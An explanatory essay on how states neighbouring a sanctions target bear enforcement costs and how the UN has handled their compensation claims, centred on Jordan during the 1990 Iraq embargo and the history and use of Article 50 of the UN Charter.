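# Compensation for Frontline States That Bear the Costs of Sanctions

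## Why neighbours bear the cost of sanctions, and what can be done for them

On 6 August 1990 the United Nations Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq, whose army had invaded Kuwait four days earlier. Iraq was the main trading partner of its neighbour Jordan and supplied about 90 per cent of Jordan's crude oil. Jordan's government could apply the ban and badly damage its own economy, or carry on trading and breach the UN Charter.

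Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel by which some states try to change the conduct of another, the target state. They also cost the states that apply them. A third state is one that loses by applying sanctions although it is neither the target nor one of the states that initiated them. Jordan was a frontline state, which is a third state that borders the target or carries its trade, so that enforcement depends on it. Compensation for such a state is any benefit it receives because it bears the cost of enforcement, such as money, credit, debt relief, trade access or permission to continue some of the forbidden trade.

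### How the Security Council imposes sanctions

The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent and able to veto a resolution. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it may act once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as a complete or partial break in economic relations, the cutting of rail, sea, air and postal links, and the end of diplomatic relations. The list is not exhaustive, as the independent research group Security Council Report (2013) pointed out. According to UN News' *UN sanctions*, the Council first imposed sanctions in 1966, on Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), a British colony whose white minority government had declared independence the year before.

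These decisions are binding because every member has agreed, in Article 25, to carry them out. Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty, so a neighbour cannot use a trade or transit agreement with the target as grounds for not complying. *The Role of Article 50 of the UN Charter* (Carver and Hulsmann 2000) also cites Article 48, under which the Council may require action from all members or only from some. The Council could therefore legally excuse a neighbour altogether, but in practice it has called on "all States".

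If a permanent member objects, the Security Council cannot act, but willing governments may impose sanctions on their own authority. In 1998, Russia would accept only an arms embargo on Yugoslavia over Kosovo, so the European Union's members, the United States, Canada and Japan added financial sanctions themselves. The UN Charter does not oblige third states to respect such sanctions, but they may still come under heavy pressure to do so.

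The Council usually creates a committee of all fifteen of its members to run each set of sanctions. The committee for Iraq was called the 661 Committee, after the resolution that created it. These committees issue guidelines, monitor enforcement with the help of expert panels, rule on requests for exceptions and, when the Council asks them to, examine requests for economic help. A neighbouring state in difficulty therefore applies to the committee.

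The system depends on the members' goodwill. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that, as of 19 August 2026, the Council had not agreed on chairs for that year's committees because of a dispute over the committee on Iran. Russia's delegation, in a United Nations meeting transcript, denies that the earlier UN sanctions on Iran ever came back into force, while other members treat them as restored. The Council therefore disagrees about whether the sanctions bind Iran's trading partners at all.

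How much a neighbour loses depends first on the kind of sanctions. Comprehensive sanctions ban nearly all trade and finance with the target. The Council imposed them on Southern Rhodesia, on Iraq, and on Serbia and Montenegro during the Yugoslav wars. Targeted sanctions apply to named persons, firms or goods and leave most trade untouched. They are usually arms embargoes, asset freezes, travel bans, or bans on particular commodities such as diamonds or timber. By 2006 comprehensive sanctions had "disappeared" from the Council's practice, according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions Committees* (2006). Targeted sanctions can still hurt a neighbour badly if they ban a good its economy depends on.

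### Why the cost falls on neighbours

In September 1990 the World Bank estimated that the Gulf crisis had cost Jordan about 30 per cent of its gross national product and Egypt, the next hardest-hit country on its list, 4 per cent. Both figures appear in the findings of Jean Ripert, a former UN director-general who visited Jordan that October and whose report the Secretary-General forwarded to the Council (Perez de Cuellar (1990), in *Carta de fecha 22 de octubre de 1990*). The figures cover the whole crisis, not only the embargo, but this doesn't explain such a wide gap between the two countries.

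Neighbours lose more partly because states tend to trade most with those nearby, and some of that trade cannot be redirected. Iraq took more than a fifth of Jordan's exports in 1989, and Ripert found that Jordanian growers had trouble selling their current crop of fruit and vegetables elsewhere. One new customer he suggested was the foreign army assembling in Saudi Arabia, which Jordan could supply by air.

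Fixed routes matter at least as much, because a state that lives partly by carrying its neighbour's trade also loses some of its own when that trade stops. Goods in transit made up 40 per cent of all trade through Aqaba, Jordan's only port, in 1989, and most of the loss there went well beyond transit fees. Jordanian firms had been sending their containers on ships that carried mainly Iraqi cargo. Once the Iraqi cargo stopped, few ships called, freight and insurance rates rose, and carriers unloaded goods bound for Jordan in ports as far apart as Spain and Sudan.

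Neighbours also make bargains that they could not easily make with more distant countries. Iraq was repaying a debt to Jordan in crude oil priced at $16.40 a barrel. Ripert put the market price for the rest of 1990 at $35 to $40. If Jordan gave up Iraqi oil, it would have to pay cash for more expensive oil and would probably stop receiving payment on the debt.

Neighbours can also lose the money their citizens send home from jobs abroad. Jordanians working elsewhere in the region sent home about as much foreign currency as the country earned from merchandise exports, and the government thought that more than 100,000 people had returned in the first two months of the crisis. The invasion itself did much of this harm, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the embargo.

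In the United Nations' *Economic Assistance to States Affected by the Implementation of the Security Council* (1993), a survey of sanctions since the 1960s, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali concluded that states next to the target, or closely tied to it, tend to suffer the most severe hardship. Jordan was an extreme case. After the Council closed off Serbia and Montenegro, Bulgaria and Romania complained of the cost of rerouting their freight, and Romania lost electricity it had bought from Yugoslavia.

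The benefits of sanctions spread much more widely than the costs. If sanctions force an aggressor to withdraw, every state gains some security, including those that gave up nothing. Suppose one neighbour's enforcement is worth *B* to all states together, the neighbour's own share of this is *b*, and enforcing costs it *c*. When *b* is smaller than *c*, the neighbour loses by enforcing, even if *B* is many times larger than *c*. The other states gain *B − b*, so as long as *B* exceeds *c*, they could pay the neighbour the missing *c − b* and still come out ahead. Such a payment, made by some members of a coalition to secure another's cooperation, is called a side payment. Threats can also secure cooperation. In August 1990, for example, President Bush threatened to blockade Aqaba. The arithmetic does not determine which of the other states should pay, and each would prefer that another did.

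A neighbour's enforcement matters so much because its border is the easiest place to evade sanctions. The Council has no customs service, so it relies on governments to police their own borders. Before August 1990, about 90 per cent of Iraq's oil exports flowed through pipelines across Turkey and Saudi Arabia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Can the Embargo on Iraq Succeed?* Once both pipelines were shut, Iraq could export oil only through war-damaged Gulf terminals, where foreign warships could intercept it, or by lorry into Jordan. Navies have no way of searching lorries inside a neighbouring country without that country's consent.

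Foreign governments were already watching that road. Truck traffic towards Iraq had risen by October. Jordan's finance minister told Ripert that the lorries, some of them refrigerated, were fetching the furniture of families who had left Kuwait, and that the government had set up two new checkpoints at the frontier. Ripert heard no doubts in Amman about the government's intentions, but people worried that profit or sympathy for Iraq might weaken the population's compliance, whatever the government ordered.

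### Two uses of "frontline state"

In the 1970s, "frontline states" referred to the African states that faced white-ruled Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. The Commonwealth Secretariat published a study of them in 1978 with the subtitle "The Burden of the Liberation Struggle". Zambia, Mozambique and Botswana all bordered Southern Rhodesia, and the UN opened special accounts on behalf of all three. Their burden was partly military. In 1977 the UN Security Council asked governments to help Mozambique cope with the loss of trade, repair the damage from Rhodesian attacks and strengthen its defences.

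In 1990 and 1991, "frontline states" meant Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, to which donors directed most of their Gulf crisis aid. Egypt was included although it has no border with Iraq. The Washington Institute's *Who Lost Jordan* reports that the Bush administration, frustrated by King Hussein's conduct and by breaches of the embargo, stopped naming Jordan among the frontline countries in need of economic help, although Jordan still bordered Iraq. Washington had come to use "frontline" to mean something close to "eligible for aid". For enforcement, what matters is whether the target needs a state's border or transport routes.

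### Forms of relief

Relief for these states has taken six main forms, which differ in who ends up paying.

| Form of relief | What the neighbour gets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Grants to support its budget or its foreign currency reserves | Taxpayers in donor states |
| Credit and debt relief | New loans on easy terms, or lower payments on old loans | Lenders, who give up interest or principal; the neighbour, for whatever it must still repay |
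| Replacement transport | Roads, railways, ports or storage that avoid the target | Donors, for most of the construction; the neighbour, for longer and dearer journeys |
| Trade preferences | Lower tariffs or larger quotas for its exports in other markets | Importing states, in lost customs revenue; their producers, in extra competition |
| Exemption | Formal permission to continue a trade that the sanctions otherwise forbid | No treasury; the pressure on the target weakens |
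| Tolerated trade | Forbidden trade that the enforcing powers know of and choose not to stop | No treasury; the pressure weakens, and other states see that the rules bend |

Cash, credit and transport need a willing donor, and the money may not be new. Boutros-Ghali found that much of the help after 1990 came out of existing aid programmes and did not always involve additional funds, a problem aid specialists call additionality. The International Monetary Fund did adapt its lending during the Gulf crisis, widening one facility to cover lost earnings from pipelines, canals and shipping, the kinds of income a transit state loses. Some help came in kind, such as the extra oil the Soviet Union sent to India and Bulgaria to replace embargoed Iraqi supplies.

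Trade preferences cost a donor's treasury little, but its own farmers and manufacturers lose out and can organise against them. Officials whom Boutros-Ghali consulted in 1993 thought that temporary tariff cuts for affected countries would also legally require a special decision by the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the world trade treaty of the time.

Exemptions and tolerated trade appeal to governments that do not want to ask a parliament for money, because neither appears in a budget. The two can be hard to tell apart. Carver and Hulsmann call Jordan's permitted purchases of Iraqi oil a de facto exemption, which suggests something less than formal approval. A Washington Institute paper from the time of the crisis lists the oil as one of two exceptions Jordan had, along with the sale of food on humanitarian grounds.

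### Fairness and incentive

Boutros-Ghali called relief "a matter of equity and a means of encouraging States to cooperate". These two reasons are often given together, but they lead to different policies.

If the purpose of compensation is fairness, every state that loses by applying sanctions has a claim in proportion to its loss. Uruguay and the Seychelles both asked for help over the sanctions on Iraq, and their case on grounds of fairness did not depend on whether Iraq could have smuggled goods through them. If the purpose is to keep sanctions working, money should go first to the states whose borders matter most for enforcement. The payments need only be large enough to keep those states enforcing the sanctions, and should end when they stop. This approach may give nothing to a small state that complies reliably, while a large state that might stop enforcing receives a lot.

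Some governments rejected the first reason when Boutros-Ghali asked for their views. They argued that the UN Charter obliges states to comply with sanctions, and that no one has a right to payment for doing a duty. Article 50 of the Charter gives a right to consult, not a right to be paid. They also feared that the Council would be paralysed if it had to find compensation before imposing sanctions as an alternative to force. This is a good argument against automatic entitlement, but it has less bearing on the second reason, because a state that is legally bound to enforce sanctions may still lack the staff for its checkpoints. Ripert wanted compensation for Jordan partly to keep the risk of evasion low.

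Payment might secure enforcement by making a reluctant government willing to enforce sanctions, or by making a willing government able to. The Council had the second in mind in 1973, when it appealed for aid to Zambia "to enhance its capacity to implement fully the mandatory sanctions policy". A willing government that lacks means will use the money to enforce sanctions, but a reluctant one may take it and not enforce them. Paying for willingness also gives neighbours a motive to exaggerate their losses, or to let a few lorries through to show that their cooperation depends on payment.

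Jordan had offers of the first kind within weeks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Jordan's Hussein Balances Nationalist, US Pressures* reported that on 14 August Bush offered aid to Jordan and other small countries if they joined the embargo. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudi Arabia to Provide Half of Jordan's Oil* (1990) reported that on 22 August Jordanian officials announced that Saudi Arabia would supply about half of Jordan's oil. Observers took this as an attempt to overcome Jordan's reluctance about the embargo. Large deliveries began in September, but the Saudis cut them off three weeks later in a dispute, and in October all of Jordan's oil was again coming from Iraq.

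## How a neighbour's losses are counted

A government that has lost trade through sanctions has reason to count every loss it suffered after they began, while a donor would rather count only those that the sanctions caused and the neighbour could not avoid. The method Boutros-Ghali set out in the United Nations report of November 1993 is closer to the donor's view. The assessor starts from the Security Council's resolution, lists the links with the target that the resolution cut, and estimates the cost of losing each one.

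### The method of 1993

Boutros-Ghali divided the losses into trade, financial and sectoral losses. Lost exports include goods that the neighbour cannot easily sell elsewhere, orders already in production, suspended building work in the target, and fees for carrying the target's freight. Lost imports include goods the neighbour cannot easily find elsewhere and goods it used to buy at a special price. Financial losses include wages that migrant workers no longer send home, frozen savings, interrupted loans and grants, and debts the target has stopped paying. Sectoral losses arise from special links with the target, such as when a refinery is left half idle without Iraqi oil or a joint venture has to close.

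The assessor subtracts the cost of imported materials from the lost export sales. A factory that exports $10 million of shirts may first import $4 million of cloth. When the exports stop, the factory no longer buys the cloth, so the country loses $6 million in foreign currency. The loss to the economy as a whole is usually smaller than that, because some of the workers and materials can go into production for the home market.

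If the neighbour can buy the same import elsewhere, only the lost discount counts. Jordan's loss on each barrel of Iraqi crude was the gap between its special price and the price of a replacement. Counting the whole oil bill would overstate the loss, since Jordan would have paid for oil in any case. If no replacement is readily available, the damage can be far greater than the discount. Boutros-Ghali cited Romania's lost electricity as an example of how the lack of a critical import can disrupt production.

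Some losses happen once, such as a cancelled contract or a bank deposit frozen in the sanctioned country. Others recur for as long as the sanctions last, such as lost exports and longer freight routes, but these tend to shrink as firms find new customers. The total depends heavily on the period the assessor chooses. Boutros-Ghali suggested counting the direct effects over the first six months to a year and then updating the estimate. This limits the claim to a period when the neighbour has had little time to adjust, and avoids guessing how well it will adjust later.

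### An invented example

In this invented example, a neighbour used to sell the target $500 million of goods a year, and imported inputs made up 40 per cent of their value. It also bought 55,000 barrels of oil a day from the target at $6 below the market price, and earned $250 million a year from carrying the target's freight.

| Item | First year | Second year, if half the exports find other buyers |
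|---|---|---|
| Exports, less imported inputs | $500m × 60% = $300m | $150m |
| Lost oil discount | $6 × 55,000 × 365 = $120m | $120m |
| Transit fees | $250m | $250m |
| Total | about $670m | about $520m |

A less careful claim based on the same events would be much larger. If oil cost $20 a barrel, a government that counted the gross value of its lost exports and the whole cost of replacement oil would claim about $1.15 billion for the first year.

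The second-year figure holds only if the new buyers pay the old price. If they pay 10 per cent less, the neighbour loses another $25 million. A frozen deposit of $100 million would raise the first-year total to $770 million and leave the second year unchanged. The example also counts the lost transit fees in full, although a railway that carries less freight spends less on imported fuel.

### Sanctions or war

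The example leaves out the war or crisis that led to the sanctions. Boutros-Ghali warned that the crisis may do a third state more harm than the embargo. Several of Yugoslavia's neighbours were also making a painful move from planned to market economies. Comparing a year's trade with its earlier trend gives a figure that combines the effects of the sanctions, the crisis and the economic transition. Boutros-Ghali wanted the effects of sanctions clearly distinguished from those of the crisis, but conceded that this might be difficult.

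Even the oil discount is open to dispute. Jordan got Iraqi crude at $16.40 a barrel, and Ripert forecast an open-market price of $35 to $40, so Jordan stood to lose roughly $19 to $24 a barrel. The market price was that high largely because of Iraq's invasion. Calculating the loss from that price attributes part of the invasion's effect to the embargo, while calculating it from the pre-crisis price understates what Jordan would have had to pay.

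Governments generally accepted that idle refineries, abandoned joint ventures and cuts in technical assistance were direct effects of the sanctions on Iraq. They disagreed about whether the same was true of the cost of bringing migrant workers home and resettling them, or of Jordan's spending on refugees.

The word "indirect" is also used inconsistently. Boutros-Ghali used it for the consequences of the crisis itself, as distinct from those of the sanctions. Experts who met at the UN five years later used it for the knock-on effects of sanctions inside the neighbour's economy, such as lost jobs and tax revenue. A government can therefore call the same cost direct or indirect, depending on which definition it uses.

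Loss figures usually come from the government seeking compensation, or from firms that hope for a share of it. The economist Slavi Slavov points out that these "competent observers" are rarely disinterested. The 21 states that sought help over the sanctions on Iraq put their losses at some $30 billion, and Turkey's own totals were disputed for years. Outside assessments offer a check on such claims. Ripert's mission assessed Jordan's losses, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank prepared estimates for donors in the Gulf crisis. Outsiders can compare a claim with published trade figures, but they have more trouble checking how much was lost while lorries queued at a border.

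### What the Compensation Commission paid for

The UN Compensation Commission had to separate the effects of war and embargo claim by claim, because many firms had lost business to both. The Security Council set up the Commission to process claims against Iraq, which Resolution 687 of 1991 had made liable for direct losses from its invasion and occupation of Kuwait.

Under the rule that the United Nations Compensation Commission's Governing Council adopted in 1992, losses caused by the embargo alone did not qualify for payment. If the invasion had directly caused the full loss, the Commission would pay even if the embargo was also a cause. For example, a Jordanian trader whose customer in Kuwait had fled the invading army could claim, although the embargo would have stopped the shipment anyway. A trader whose customer in Baghdad was still ready to pay, and who stopped delivering only because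 of the embargo, could not. In December 1992 the Governing Council addressed losses with both causes in a separate decision, *Compensation for Business Losses Resulting from Iraq's Unlawful Invasion and Occupation* (1993).

Claimants had to prove their losses in some detail. The United Nations Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners* (2001) covers claims from the state telephone agencies of Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Tunisia and Turkey, which had lost revenue from calls to Iraq or Kuwait. A firm outside the war zone had to show that it had dealt regularly with the other party, had good reason to expect those dealings to continue on known terms, and had earned a consistent income from them. The three commissioners hired accountants and loss adjusters, subtracted anything the claimant had already received for the same loss, and reduced the award where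 the evidence was weak.

The Commission also left out some losses that Boutros-Ghali's 1993 method includes. Resolution 687 excluded Iraq's debts from before the invasion. The United Nations Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners* (2000) records that the same commissioners took this to rule out payment for work finished before 2 May 1990 and for old loans that Iraq had rescheduled. Under Boutros-Ghali's method, a neighbour could count interrupted repayments of such debts as a financial loss.

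The Commission paid its last award, more than $629 million to Kuwait, in January 2022 (Bettauer 2022, *Introductory Note to Governing Council Decision 277*). Iraq paid for the direct damage of its invasion, but neighbours could not recover losses caused by the embargo alone through the Commission.

### The expert group of 1998

The UN's economic department called a meeting of experts in New York in June 1998 to work out a common method. Global Policy Forum, an organisation that monitors the UN, keeps a copy of their findings, *Developing a Possible Methodology for Assessing the Consequences Actually Incurred*. The group retained most of the 1993 rules but warned against double counting. A lost export order, the output it would have required and the tax on that output are largely the same money, so a claim that adds all three is too high. The group also warned that every estimate of loss depends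 on what would have happened without sanctions, which nobody can observe.

The group considered five ways of making the comparison.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Balance-of-payments series | Compares trade and financial flows before and after sanctions | Includes the effects of other shocks |
| Survey of firms | Relates each firm's fall in sales or jobs to its earlier reliance on the target | Misses firms that gained; needs a survey from before the sanctions |
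| Gravity model | Predicts normal trade between two countries and measures the shortfall | Leaves out lost output at home and trade that moved elsewhere |
| Regression on income shocks | Uses many past crises to estimate how far a country's income falls when a trading partner's economy shrinks | Gives an average, which no one can trace to particular losses |
| Ranking of perceptions | Asks people to score the effects, for example from 1 to 9, and derives priorities | Respondents may exaggerate |

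The survey needs careful sampling because the firms that volunteer are mostly those that were hurt. The experts recommended using as many of the methods as data and money allowed but did not choose between them, so a government could still select the one that gave the largest figure.

Global Policy Forum's *Conclusions and Recommendations* suggests that the Council ask the Secretary-General, before it imposes sanctions, to estimate their effects on third states. He could do this in about two weeks from existing trade statistics. The Secretariat would then monitor the effects and help governments prepare their claims from a common list, so that the Council could compare them. For the worst-hit states, a special representative would make a full assessment. An early estimate is useful because it is made before the affected governments submit claims, and the Council can use it to see which neighbours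 it will need to help.

The proposals made little headway. The Secretary-General invited all governments to comment, and the United Nations (1999) report summarised replies from five. Poland wanted losses totalled after the sanctions ended, since damage to transport might only appear later, and a claim limited to the first year could miss it. Russia claimed that it had lost far more from the sanctions on Iraq, Libya and Yugoslavia than those countries' neighbours had. It also asked how any formula would allow for a country's size. A large economy can lose more dollars than a small neighbour and suffer much less, which is why Boutros-Ghali had wanted assessors to consider a state's reserves, budget and employment as well as its losses. In April 2000 a UN committee was still recommending that the General Assembly continue to consider the findings, according to a United Nations (2000) press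 release.

### Estimates from trade statistics

Economists have since applied the gravity model to neighbours. It predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them, adjusted for factors such as a shared border or language. Slavov (2004), in *Innocent or Not-So-Innocent Bystanders*, used it to study neighbours' trade with the rest of the world, with data on 82 countries from 1989 to 2000, a period that included twelve UN sanctions regimes. Blocked routes should reduce that trade, while smuggling should increase it, because the neighbour then buys and sells abroad on the target's behalf.

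In Slavov's simplest estimate, a neighbour's trade during sanctions was about 36 per cent lower than predicted (a coefficient of −0.44 in a logarithmic model). When he compared each pair of countries with its own record in years without sanctions, a technique called fixed effects, the fall was about 1 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Estimated separately, exports fell by about 4 per cent and imports by about 3 per cent, both statistically significant.

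Slavov prefers the larger estimate and treats the others as checks, partly because fixed effects use up much of the information in the data. That reason is hard to accept with more than 59,000 observations. Neighbours of sanctioned states in his sample include Burundi, Chad and Niger, which may trade less than the model predicts for reasons unrelated to sanctions. Comparing a country with its own past is also closer to what a claim for compensation has to establish, though the comparison is weaker for Iraq because the data contain only one year, 1989, in which it was not under sanctions.

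An assessor could not work out Jordan's losses from these percentages. The study covers recorded trade in goods, so it omits transit fees. It also averages the near-total embargo on Iraq with much narrower measures, such as those on Rwanda, where only an arms embargo on non-government forces remained after 1995. Most of the targets were also at war, so the estimates have the same attribution problem as the claims. The 2004 paper was a preliminary draft, but in the version published in 2007 Slavov still concluded that neighbours were, on balance, innocent bystanders.

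Newer techniques may change these figures. *From Imposition to Lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) estimates that sanctions reduce trade between the states that impose them and the target by 58 per cent, one and a half times the estimate from the standard method, which is also a fixed-effects method. The study was not designed to measure neighbours' losses, but its result is a reason for caution about Slavov's smaller figures, which could be too high or too low.

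Neighbours may also gain from sanctions. Suprunenko's *Not-so-innocent bystanders* examines their trade with sanctioned countries between 2002 and 2022, looking separately at arms, machinery and goods with both civilian and military uses. Boutros-Ghali's method does not deduct such gains, so a government could claim the full value of its lost exports while its traders profited from evading the embargo.

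## Article 50 of the UN Charter: a right to consult, not to be paid

Article 50 of the UN Charter applies when the Security Council takes preventive or enforcement measures, such as sanctions, against a state. It gives any other state "confronted with special economic problems arising from the carrying out of those measures" the right to consult the Council "with regard to a solution".

This wording limits who can use the article. The measures must come from the Council, so a state cannot use it for trade lost to sanctions that the United States or the European Union imposed on their own authority. The problems must be special, which seems to exclude a loss that every state shares, such as a general rise in the price of oil. They must also arise from carrying out the measures, so a state that goes on trading with the target cannot use the article. A state need not belong to the UN to use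 it. Switzerland did not join until 2002, but Carver and Hulsmann note that it applied UN sanctions as a matter of practice.

Article 50 does not oblige the Council to find a solution or determine who would pay for one. Article 49 comes closer to a duty to pay, because it requires members to "join in affording mutual assistance in carrying out the measures" that the Council has decided on. Some governments have read this as a duty to help one another with enforcement, for instance by lending customs officers, while others have read it as a duty to share the costs of enforcement too. Neither article sets an amount or names a body to collect it.

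### From the League to the Charter

The idea of mutual support is older than the UN. Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, required members to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant. In the article's third paragraph, members promised to support one another in these measures "in order to minimise the loss and inconvenience" that resulted.

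The League of Nations tried mutual support in 1935, after Italy invaded Ethiopia. Under the fifth proposal adopted by the committee that coordinated the sanctions, participating governments were to buy from one another goods they had previously bought from Italy, and to negotiate with any participant that had lost sales there. They set up no common fund to cover losses. Yugoslavia, which had sold Italy much of its timber and livestock, won some concessions from Britain on farm goods, but these were small compared with the lost market. Germany, which had left the League, took a growing share of Yugoslav exports. The League lifted the sanctions in July 1936.

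The drafters of the Charter kept the League Covenant's mutual assistance but left out its words about minimising loss. In 1992, a diplomat speaking for 33 states cited the Covenant as proof that "mutual assistance" in Article 49 meant a fair sharing of costs, but the omission could equally suggest that the drafters wanted to promise less. In the 1950s, when UN members were working out how the General Assembly might recommend sanctions if the Security Council was deadlocked, the Collective Measures Committee wanted Articles 49 and 50 to apply to those sanctions too.

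### What the International Court said in 1962

The strongest legal support for payment comes from an International Court of Justice case about peacekeeping costs rather than sanctions. Some members had refused to pay for operations in the Middle East and the Congo, and the General Assembly asked the Court whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization", which members must share under Article 17 of the Charter. One argument was that the costs fell under Article 43, which provides for agreements between the Security Council and members on supplying armed forces.

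The Court rejected that argument, observing that nobody could foresee the full financial effect of enforcement measures and citing Article 50 as evidence. The judges wrote that the Council, presumably, "might determine that the overburdened State was entitled to some financial assistance", and that any such assistance from the UN itself would clearly be part of the organisation's expenses. *Article 50*, an entry in the UN's record of how its bodies have applied the Charter, includes the passage.

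If compensation counted as a UN expense, members would have to pay their share, and a neighbour's relief would no longer depend on voluntary contributions. But the judges' remark was incidental, and their opinion was advisory, so it was not binding. Although they did establish that the Charter allows the UN to pay, they left the decision to the Security Council, which could also determine that a state was entitled to nothing.

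### The first claims

By then no state had made a claim, because the Council had not yet imposed mandatory sanctions. Portugal was the first to approach the Council, in August 1966, on behalf of its colony Mozambique, whose ports served landlocked Southern Rhodesia. It disputed the validity of a resolution the Council had passed that April and asked whether the Council intended to apply Article 50. In February 1967 it asked for consultations on how to pay "the compensation to which the province of Mozambique has a right". Carver and Hulsmann record that the Portuguese government estimated the losses, mostly at the ports, at £10 million by the end of 1966.

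Malawi, another neighbour, wrote in the same month. It mentioned its special problems and offered to consult if the Council thought this appropriate, but made no demand. The Secretary-General passed both communications on, and the Council acted on neither.

Portugal had a weak claim because it wanted payment for applying sanctions whose legality it disputed and which it did little to enforce. That doesn't explain why the Council also ignored Malawi. Under the same sanctions, the Council organised help for Zambia, which had raised its difficulties without citing Article 50, and later for independent Mozambique, which had cited it. The Council's response seems to have depended more on whether it wanted to help a government than on how that government framed its request.

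### A claim over Iraq, step by step

The sanctions on Iraq brought far more claims. Resolution 661, which imposed them on 6 August 1990, did not mention Article 50. According to Carver and Hulsmann, Jordan still applied within two weeks, and another five states within three weeks. On 22 August the Council's members asked the 661 Committee to consider the requests. Resolution 669 of 24 September formally told the committee to examine them and recommend action to the Council's president. In the Rhodesian case the Council had dealt with requests itself.

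The Committee considered Jordan's case first and found its difficulties unique. It asked the Secretary-General for a full assessment, which Ripert carried out that October. It set up a working group for the other twenty claimants. Each government submitted a written account of its losses, and its representatives then presented the case in person. The UN Secretariat supplied economic information. The group admitted at the outset that it lacked the resources and expertise for close analysis, and chose a broad approach.

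The working group drafted a decision on each claimant and sent it to the Committee. In each decision it adopted, the Committee recognised the urgent need to help the country and named its main losses. It then appealed to all states for immediate technical, financial and material assistance, and invited UN agencies, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the regional development banks to review their programmes for the country. The Council's president passed the recommendation to the Secretary-General, who wrote to every foreign minister to support it and asked what their governments had done.

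| Step | Jordan | The other twenty states |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to the Council | August 1990 | August 1990 to February 1991 |
| Committee's recommendation | 18 September 1990 | December 1990 and March 1991 |
| Council's president passes it on | 24 September 1990 | December 1990 and March 1991 |
| Secretary-General's appeal to all governments | 30 October 1990 | 23 January and 9 April 1991 |

Bulgaria wrote on 21 August 1990, but the appeal on its behalf went out five months later, on 23 January 1991, after the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait had begun. Even for Jordan, whose economy was plainly in danger, more than two months passed between the first letter and the appeal. Any government could decline these appeals. Boutros-Ghali later complained that assessments had varied so much from case to case that they produced "only general exhortations to the donor community".

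### What the 21 claimants received

Twenty-one states invoked Article 50 over Iraq, more than in any earlier case. By their own estimate, they lost more than $30 billion in total. Only Jordan and Syria shared a border with Iraq. The others included India, Poland, the Philippines and Viet Nam, whose losses came partly from workers, contracts and debts in Iraq and Kuwait. Yugoslavia invoked Article 50 in August 1990 and came under UN sanctions itself within two years.

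On 22 March 1991 all 21 states sent the Council a joint memorandum saying that the appeals "have not evoked responses commensurate with the urgent needs of the affected countries". They asked donors for additional money and the Council for renewed attention. After hearing two oral reports from the Secretary-General, the Council's members issued "a solemn appeal" on 29 April to governments and international institutions to respond quickly.

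The memorandum's assessment was early, coming only three days after the Committee adopted its last recommendations and two months after the first appeal for the twenty. Later evidence supports the complaint, though. In December 1991, the UN Development Programme convened possible donors to discuss a recovery plan for countries affected by the Gulf crisis. They welcomed the plan but offered no additional funding, and the agency closed its Gulf task force in February 1992.

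Twenty-five governments sent the Secretary-General details of what they had given to countries affected by the crisis in general. Most of the money had gone to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, although Egypt and Turkey had not invoked Article 50. A state could therefore receive large sums without making a claim, and completing every step of the claims process could still bring in little.

It is hard to work out how much relief any claim brought. The World Bank lent eleven of the claimants about $4.6 billion in its 1992 financial year, a substantial sum beside $30 billion, but this was its total lending to those countries. It covered 35 projects in ten sectors as well as loans for economic reform, and about two-thirds of it came from the arm of the Bank that lends on harder terms. The International Monetary Fund told the UN that it could not separate out help given because of the sanctions, since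 it supports a country's balance of payments as a whole. The UN survey of 1993 therefore gives no total for relief under Article 50.

### Yugoslavia and Libya

The Council followed the same procedure with the sanctions on Serbia and Montenegro. Resolution 757 of 30 May 1992 recalled the right to consult, but the Council did not ask its Yugoslavia committee to consider the requests until April 1993. Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Macedonia, Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine invoked Article 50. Uganda also asked for help because a Yugoslav firm had stopped work on an important road there.

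By August 1993 the committee had recommended assistance for six of the eight, in much the same words as in the Iraq case. Boutros-Ghali wrote to all governments on their behalf, and by November eleven had answered. Four developing countries replied that they could not afford to help. Ecuador, Turkey and Hungary, which was one of the six, described the harm sanctions had done to their own economies. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development had not yet answered.

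When the Council imposed an air and arms embargo on Libya in March 1992, it told the new Libya committee in the same resolution to give special attention to Article 50 communications from neighbouring states. Hardly any came. Bulgaria announced that it would submit a memorandum but never did. Sudan, which bordered Libya, described its losses but neither cited the article nor asked directly for assistance. The Council took no specific action. Between 1990 and 1993, two near-total trade bans produced 28 claims under Article 50, with Bulgaria and Romania claiming over both. The narrower Libyan embargo produced none, although it was the only one of the three with a procedure for claims in place from the start.

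### The argument over a fund

The 21 claimants' experience led to a campaign for something more dependable than appeals. In February 1992, 33 states told the Special Committee on the Charter, where UN members discuss how the Charter works, that the UN lacked adequate arrangements for applying Articles 49 and 50. The diplomat who introduced their paper wanted an automatic mechanism.

A year later the committee had two draft resolutions before it. Nineteen states proposed a standing fund under the General Assembly, with rules that both the Assembly and the Council would approve. India and Nepal proposed that the Council create and run a separate trust fund each time it imposed sanctions. Under both plans the money would come partly from donations and partly from a percentage of members' compulsory contributions. The supporters who wrote to Boutros-Ghali wanted to use the scale for peacekeeping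 contributions, under which the Council's five permanent members pay extra. The fund would cover lost trade, lost remittances, the cost of bringing workers home and higher energy costs. Private firms and individuals could also claim compensation.

Supporters appealed to fairness and the incentive to cooperate, and could also show that the existing system did not work. Boutros-Ghali conceded this in May 1993, when he told governments that there was "no mechanism to address the spirit of Article 50 effectively and systematically".

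Opponents of a right to compensation argued that states are not owed payment for carrying out a Charter duty, and that having to find money before acting could paralyse the Security Council. They preferred to consider each case sympathetically, with the World Bank and similar lenders providing the money.

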